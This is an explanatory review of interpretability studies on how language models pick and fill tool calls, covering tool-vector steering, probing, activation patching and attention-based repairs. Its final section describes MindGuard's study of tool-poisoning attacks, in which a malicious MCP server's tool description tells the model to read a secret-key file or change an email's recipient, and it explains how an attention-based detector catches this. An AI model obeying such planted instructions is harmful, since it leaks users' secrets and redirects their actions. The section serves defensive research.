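Once a model has begun a call, it has to choose which tool to name. This choice is separate from the decision to make a call, which Gong and colleagues traced to a default that some requests suppress. In the weather prompt, the choice of tool can fail at three points. The later positions may attend too little to the temperature tool's description. They may attend to it, but the state at the prediction position may still not represent that tool as the right one. Or the state may represent the right tool, but the last layers may give another name the highest logit. The third case is a failure of the readout, the late computation that turns an internal state into a token. The wrong call looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

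### Tool vectors

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* deals mainly with the second and third points. The paper appeared in May 2026, and a later revision changed its scoring and one of its main conclusions. The numbers here come from the revised version unless noted otherwise.

The prompt lists 15 tools by name and parameters, and the answer already contains the opening of a JSON call, so the next token begins the tool's name. For each tool $a$, the researchers average the residual stream at the last position over two example requests. (Some smaller tests use three.) This average is the tool vector $\bar h_a$. To switch a call from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add a multiple of the difference between two tool vectors to the state $h$ of a new request:

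$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a), \qquad \alpha = 0.7 .$$

Subtracting one average from the other removes what they share, such as the tool list and the call format. The test covered all 210 ordered pairs of tools and used a third request per tool, which had not contributed to the vectors. The table shows how often the model wrote the target tool's full name after steering in the last layer.

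| Family | Calls switched to the target tool, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 7 (270M), 31 (1B), 56 (4B), 73 (12B), 78 (27B) |
| Qwen3 | 45 (0.6B), 69 (1.7B), 71 (4B), 77 (8B), 78 (14B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 73 (7B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 60 (8B) |

With steering, the eight models with at least four billion parameters named the target 56% to 78% of the time. Without it, they did so in at most 3 of the 210 pairs. The first version reported 77–100%, but it gave credit when only the beginning of the name matched.

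That difference in scoring matters because four of the 15 tools have names beginning with "get": get_weather, get_stock_price, get_news and get_directions. Steering in the last layer changes only the first generated token. The model then writes the rest of the name from unaltered states, usually completing it as whichever "get" tool suits the request. Full-name success was 11–20% for these four targets and 71–99% for the others. This limited the method to 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%, a ceiling that the largest Gemma and Qwen models had already reached. After the researchers renamed the tools to remove the overlap, success rose to about 90% in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. In the weather prompt, both names begin with "get_current_", so steering would have to happen at the token where they diverge.

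Steering is less reliable between tools with similar meanings. It never turned send_email into send_message in four trials each on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it failed in all ten trials on a set of similar sports APIs in Gemma 3 4B. The vectors of such tools are almost parallel, so there is little difference between them for steering to add. On MetaTool, a benchmark with ten candidate tools per request, steering still switched 47–57% of calls in the third of tool pairs with the most similar vectors, compared with 67–84% in the least similar third.

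### A tool or only a topic

A vector averaged from weather requests might represent the topic of weather and nothing about tools. Tests on ToolBench, a collection of real APIs, don't rule this out. Steering produced a call to an API from the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs, but to the exact target in only 8 to 12. A vector built from domain averages did just as well. However, the three APIs in each domain shared their first token, so this test could hardly have detected a tool-specific signal.

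Fourteen airline customer-service tools provide a better test because their topic is nearly constant. In five Gemma and Qwen models, a linear probe on the state just before the tool's name predicted which tool the model would call with 61–89% accuracy. Always guessing the most frequent tool would score at most 57%. Steering between two airline-specific tools also worked, but less often than in the full set of pairs (52% against 70% in Gemma 3 4B, 44% against 60% in Qwen3 4B). Topic therefore seems to account for some of the effect, but not all.

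The state also depends on which tools are available, so it doesn't represent the request alone. The researchers deleted the tool a request called for from the list and noted which replacement the model named. They then compared the states from before and after the deletion with the vectors of the remaining tools. In the last layer, only one of the two states was closer to the replacement's vector than to any other remaining tool's in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the state after the deletion.

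The same comparison can flag likely mistakes, because a call is more likely to be wrong when the new request's state is about equally close to two tool vectors. Across four models, predicting errors from the gap in closeness between the two tools gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. In three of the four, the gap was a better predictor than the model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name. The model's probabilities for the complete names predicted errors about as well as the gap but took far longer to compute. These comparisons are rough because there were only 13 to 61 errors per model.

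### The output weights or the middle layers

In the last layer, steering may work just by raising the logit of the target's first token. The first version tested this by splitting each steering vector into a part along the target's output direction (the direction in the residual stream that sets this logit) and a remainder. The part along the output direction, scaled up to the full vector's length, switched 93–100% of calls, while the remainder switched at most 17%. The first version concluded that the effect is concentrated in the output weights, and the abstract on the conference's website still includes this conclusion.

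But a vector added at the last layer can act only through the output weights, because no layers follow it. Testing whether earlier layers hold a more general representation of the tool requires steering at those layers. The revision did this with vectors of equal length. The table gives the percentage of calls that switched to the target tool. Layers are numbered from zero, and the last column omits the 12 pairs in which both names start with "get".

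| Model and layer | Steering vector | Same, without its output part | Output directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 44 | 44 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 57 | 0 | 69 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24 | 60 | 54 | 25 |
| Qwen3 4B, last layer | 71 | 1 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 60 | 0 | 80 |

In the middle layers, removing the output part of the steering vector has little effect, and the output directions alone achieve much less than the full vector. The middle layers must therefore contain information about the tool that later layers then convert into a name. The researchers picked these layers because the contrast was large there, but steering also worked better than the target's output direction when they held out different requests.

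The tool vectors, which are estimated from a few examples, capture only part of what distinguishes two tools inside the model. The researchers also took the natural difference between the states of two requests that call different tools and inserted only the part along the steering vector. Depending on the model and layer, this part had 30–84% of the effect of the full difference. The remainder had 17–49%, while a random vector had almost none.

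### Attention heads, MLPs and model families

To find which components contribute to the choice of tool, the researchers replaced the output of each attention head and each MLP with its output from a request for another tool. Attention heads accounted for 80% of the summed effect in Gemma 3 4B and 88% in Qwen3 4B. These shares mostly reflect the number of components, since Gemma has 272 heads and 34 MLPs, and Qwen has 1,152 heads and 36 MLPs. An average MLP had 1.9 times the effect of an average head in Gemma and 4.2 times in Qwen. However, Gemma's strongest heads, two of them in layer 17, had larger effects than its strongest MLPs, while in Qwen the strongest heads and the strongest MLPs were about equal.

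A second experiment patched one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, at either the words of the request or the last position. At the last position, patching the attention output of a single layer moved 44% of the logit gap between the two tools in Gemma (layer 23) and 41% in Qwen (layer 24). Patching the MLP outputs of those layers moved 2% and 3%. For the decision to call a tool, by contrast, Gong and colleagues found that MLPs wrote most of the tool-call vector. In both models, the last MLP lowers the logit of the tool that the model is about to name.

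The patched prompts differed only in the request, which limits what we can learn from them about the descriptions. If the tool list comes first, the causal mask makes the states at the descriptions identical in both runs. The important heads could be attending to the request itself, or a changed query could be making them attend to a different description. Patching a head's whole output cannot distinguish these cases, but splitting the output by source position could, as in the earlier section on attention.

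Families also differ in the depth at which steering starts to work. Steering halfway through Llama 3.1 8B switched a quarter of calls, while in Qwen3 4B it did very little until about two thirds of the way through. A vector taken from Gemma and inserted directly into Qwen switched no calls, although the states of the two 4B models have the same number of entries. Each model learns its own set of directions in training, so this result is unsurprising and doesn't show that the two represent tools differently. Zeng, Feng and Chen fitted a linear map before exchanging blocks between Qwen and Granite, but nobody has yet tried this with tool vectors.

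### Attention to the right tool in failed choices

A model may choose the wrong tool because it overlooks the right description in a long list. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of requests to real functions. Chen computed the average log-probability of the tokens in each candidate tool's name and counted the highest-scoring name as the model's choice, rather than letting the model write freely. The right tool scored highest in 78% of the 900 cases, leaving 198 failures.

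In 80% of these failures, the right tool's description received more attention from the last prompt token than any other description. Chance would give 21%, because each task offered about five tools. The rate was 71% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 80% in Llama and 86% in Qwen2.5-7B. The chosen tool's description received more attention than the right tool's in only 10% of failures.

Chen then tried to repair the failures. Two repairs edited the prompt, by moving the right tool to the front or by listing it twice. The others changed the model's computation. One of these, the attention boost, adds a constant $\delta$ to every attention score between a later position and the right tool's segment $S$, in every head and layer:

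$$s'_{ti} = s_{ti} + \delta \quad \text{for } i \in S .$$

| Repair | Failures repaired (%) | Correct choices broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the right tool to the front | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Raise the logits of the right name | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| Boost attention to the right tool ($\delta = 8$) | 90.9 | 2.7 |
| Boost attention to its description but not its name | 43.9 | 38.7 |
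| Steer towards the right tool | 90.9 | 1.9 |

Chen puts the upper limit for prompt edits at 23% and the range for the main internal interventions at 59–91%.

### Does the fault lie in the readout?

From these results, Chen concludes that the models take in the right description and fail in the readout. The argument has four premises:

1. Before a wrong choice, the right tool's description usually receives the most attention.
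2. If a description receives the most attention, the information needed to choose it has reached the prediction position.
3. Changing the prompt repairs few failures, while changing the computation after the prompt repairs most of them.
4. Two different internal changes repair the same failures, so both must act on the same late bottleneck.

The first premise holds for the test as Chen ran it, but most of the 198 failures come from how the test scored the tool names. When the same models wrote their calls freely on the same tasks, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time and made about 64 errors. In at least 134 of the failures, therefore, the model would have named the right tool if it had written the call freely. Chen also summed attention over whole segments, which favours long descriptions, and the 21% chance figure doesn't account for this.

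The second premise raises the old dispute over whether attention explains a model's output, because a head's attention weights don't show what information it carries. Chen replies that this objection doesn't apply, because the experiments change the attention and the choice changes with it. Across four models, raising $\delta$ from −12 to +12 increased correct choices from 19% to 97%, and boosting attention to a wrong tool made correct choices collapse. This shows that attention to a description can determine the choice, but not that the attention measured in the failed cases had already delivered the information needed to choose correctly.

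Attention before the choice also predicts failure less well than attention afterwards. Chen measured the margin, which is the attention to the right tool minus the average attention to the others. On the leaderboard tasks, the margin separated right from wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.893 from the tokens of the finished answer and 0.787 from the last prompt token. On simpler artificial tasks, the figures were 0.751 and 0.603. The finished answer includes the tool's name, so heads that copy a name could inflate the first figure in each pair. But when Chen left out the name's tokens on the leaderboard tasks, the AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.876. Attention from the answer comes after the choice, though, so it can't have caused the choice.

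The pre-decision scores weaken the argument whether 0.787 or 0.603 is typical. If 0.787 is typical, failures already differ from successes in how much attention the right tool gets, so the problem starts before the readout. If 0.603 is typical, attention at that point is only a weak predictor of the choice, so the finding that the right tool got the most attention is weak evidence for the argument.

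The third premise compares repairs of very different strength. All six repairs used the answer key, but the internal ones pushed the model directly towards the right name. Raising the logits of a name would repair some failures even if the model had never received the description. Steering can also override the model's choice, since the tool vectors above moved most calls from the right tool to a wrong one. A high repair rate therefore shows that the intervention is powerful, but it doesn't show that the model had the right answer and failed to use it.

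The attention boost is also strong. With $\delta = 8$, it raises a segment's share of a head's attention weight from 0.1% to about 75%. When the models wrote freely, this lowered the share of correct names from 93% to 20%. A weaker boost ($\delta = 2$) corrected 67% of the remaining errors but made 4% of the correct choices wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point.

Boosting attention moves more information from the description to later positions, so its success also fits the view that too little information had arrived. Chen replies that the right tool usually already has a lead, but one too small for it to be chosen, and that the boost enlarges this lead. Chen tested this by boosting one quarter of the layers at a time in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the last quarter raised correct choices from 82% to 99%, while boosting either of the first two quarters made the right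 tool less likely. This places the fault in the late layers. But attention heads there still bring in information from the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the fault is in late retrieval or in readout.

Chen supports the fourth premise with the overlap between the failures repaired by the attention boost and those repaired by steering. Of the failures that at least one method repaired, 86.5% were repaired by both. But each method repaired 180 of the 198 failures, so the overlap could not have been below about 82%, and two unrelated methods with the same success rates would average about 83%. Chen acknowledges that part of the overlap is mechanical, because both methods aim at the right tool. The figure is so close to chance that it provides almost no evidence of a shared bottleneck.

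A better case for a readout failure comes from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. According to the first version of the tool-vector paper, Gemma 3 4B's base model named the right tool in only 3% of leaderboard requests, though the nearest tool vector was right in 75%. The instruction-tuned version named the right tool in 92%, while the nearest vector was right in only 74%, so this simple reading of its internal state revealed no knowledge that it failed to use. In the revision, Qwen3 4B's base model names the right tool in 58% of requests, or 80% when the prompt includes the start of the JSON call, so the gap depends on the model family even among base models.

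### A selector without the answer key

The strongest support for Chen's view comes from a method that isn't given the right tool. For each request, it takes the three tools whose names score highest. If the gap between the top two scores is below the model's median gap, it replaces the model's choice with whichever of the three tools gets the most attention from the last prompt token.

This raised the share of correct choices in the three models from 78.0% to 89.9%, correcting 128 wrong choices and introducing 21 new errors. The gain was 6.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 17.7 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3 in Llama. On Seal-Tools, a second benchmark, the share rose from 75.9% to 90.7%. It also rose in two newer models, by 7.7 points in Qwen3-8B and 12.7 in xLAM-2-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned for tool use. Attention before the choice therefore contains information about the right tool that the scored names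 don't reflect.

The practical gain is much smaller, because 89.9% is below the 92.9% that the models reached by writing freely. When Chen instead gave the models the selector's choice as a hint in the prompt, the share of fully correct calls rose by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B improved clearly, by 6.0 points. In conversations with several steps, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points.

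Following attention only in uncertain cases is essential in some models. On artificial tasks with easily confused tools, following it every time raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 19.9 points but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 4.7. With the restriction, Llama improved by 12.6 points and Qwen by 11.0. The attention boost worked in all ten models from 3 to 32 billion parameters that could accept it, including Qwen, Llama, Yi and a Mistral-based model. Phi-3.5 did not respond, but only because its software ignores the modified attention mask.

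### How the arguments are filled in

After the tool's name, the model writes the arguments, and it can work out most of their form from the name. When steering changed a call from setting an alarm to looking up a share price, the model replaced the argument "time" with "ticker". The paper's first version interpreted this as evidence that the steering vector contains information about the tool's interface, but it also reported a control that suggests otherwise. Writing the new tool's name into the prompt without steering produced arguments that fitted the new tool about as often. In the revised results, the rates were 70% with either method in Gemma 3 4B, and 27% with the written name against 23% with steering in Qwen3 4B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was higher with the written name (53% against 43%), but the difference disappeared among the pairs in which steering had changed the name.

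Argument names also matter. When the researchers replaced them with labels such as "p1" and "p2" in the tool list, only 10% of Gemma's calls, 30% of Llama's and none of Qwen's used the labels correctly. The models apparently rely partly on argument names familiar from training.

The argument values have to come from somewhere else. Steering from "Tokyo" towards "Paris" while keeping the same tool changed no argument in 30 trials on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers intervened only at the last prompt token, before the model had written the tool's name. An attention head at a later position can still copy "Tokyo" from the request, much like the retrieval heads described earlier. If the request contains no suitable value, the model may invent one. When the researchers steered a request for a 7am alarm to the share-price tool, Gemma and Qwen filled in Apple's ticker and Llama filled in "ALRM", though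 the request mentioned no company.

Choosing the right tool is only part of a correct call. When the three models Chen tested wrote freely, they named the right tool in about 93% of cases but produced a fully correct call in only 57%. Forcing the right name lowered the share of fully correct calls to 41%, because it pulled the models out of their usual call format. Boosting attention to the right tool fixed 13% of the incorrect calls but broke 13% of the correct ones. Chen infers that a call's arguments depend more on the request and the model's reasoning than on the tool's description.

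### Finding the description behind a call

Arguments can also depend on the description of a tool that the model never calls. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that exploit this. Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets outside servers register tools and supply their descriptions. A malicious server can add an instruction to a description, such as to read a file of secret keys before creating a directory. When the user asks for a new directory, the model calls a legitimate file-reading tool instead. In another form of the attack, the model calls the right tool with altered arguments, such as a different recipient for an email. The malicious tool never runs, so software that monitors only the calls cannot trace the attack to it.

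MindGuard, Wang and colleagues' detector, uses attention to trace a tool call to its source. It divides the prompt into the user's request and the individual tools, filters out attention sinks, and adds up the attention from the generated call to each part. These totals become the edge weights of a graph and represent each part's influence on the call. In a normal call, most of the attention goes to the request and the called tool. In a hijacked call, a tool that the model does not call receives a lot of attention, and the request receives little. The detector compares these amounts within each prompt because absolute levels vary between sets of tools.

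MindGuard detected hijacked calls with an average precision of 94–99% and identified the responsible tool in 95–100% of cases, taking less than a second per call. Wang and colleagues treat attention as a practical signal and do not claim that it proves what caused a call. A detector doesn't need that proof if the pattern is reliable. Detection is also easier than supporting Chen's argument because MindGuard examines a finished call, and attention from finished calls was the better predictor in Chen's data too.

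In most of the failures Chen reports, the right tool received the most attention although the model picked another. Strong attention to an uncalled tool is one of MindGuard's two warning signs, so such failures could cause false alarms. The other sign, weak attention to the request, might separate an ordinary mistake from an attack. An auditor could test whether a suspicious description caused a call by deleting the description, or blocking attention to it, and checking whether the model still makes the same call.
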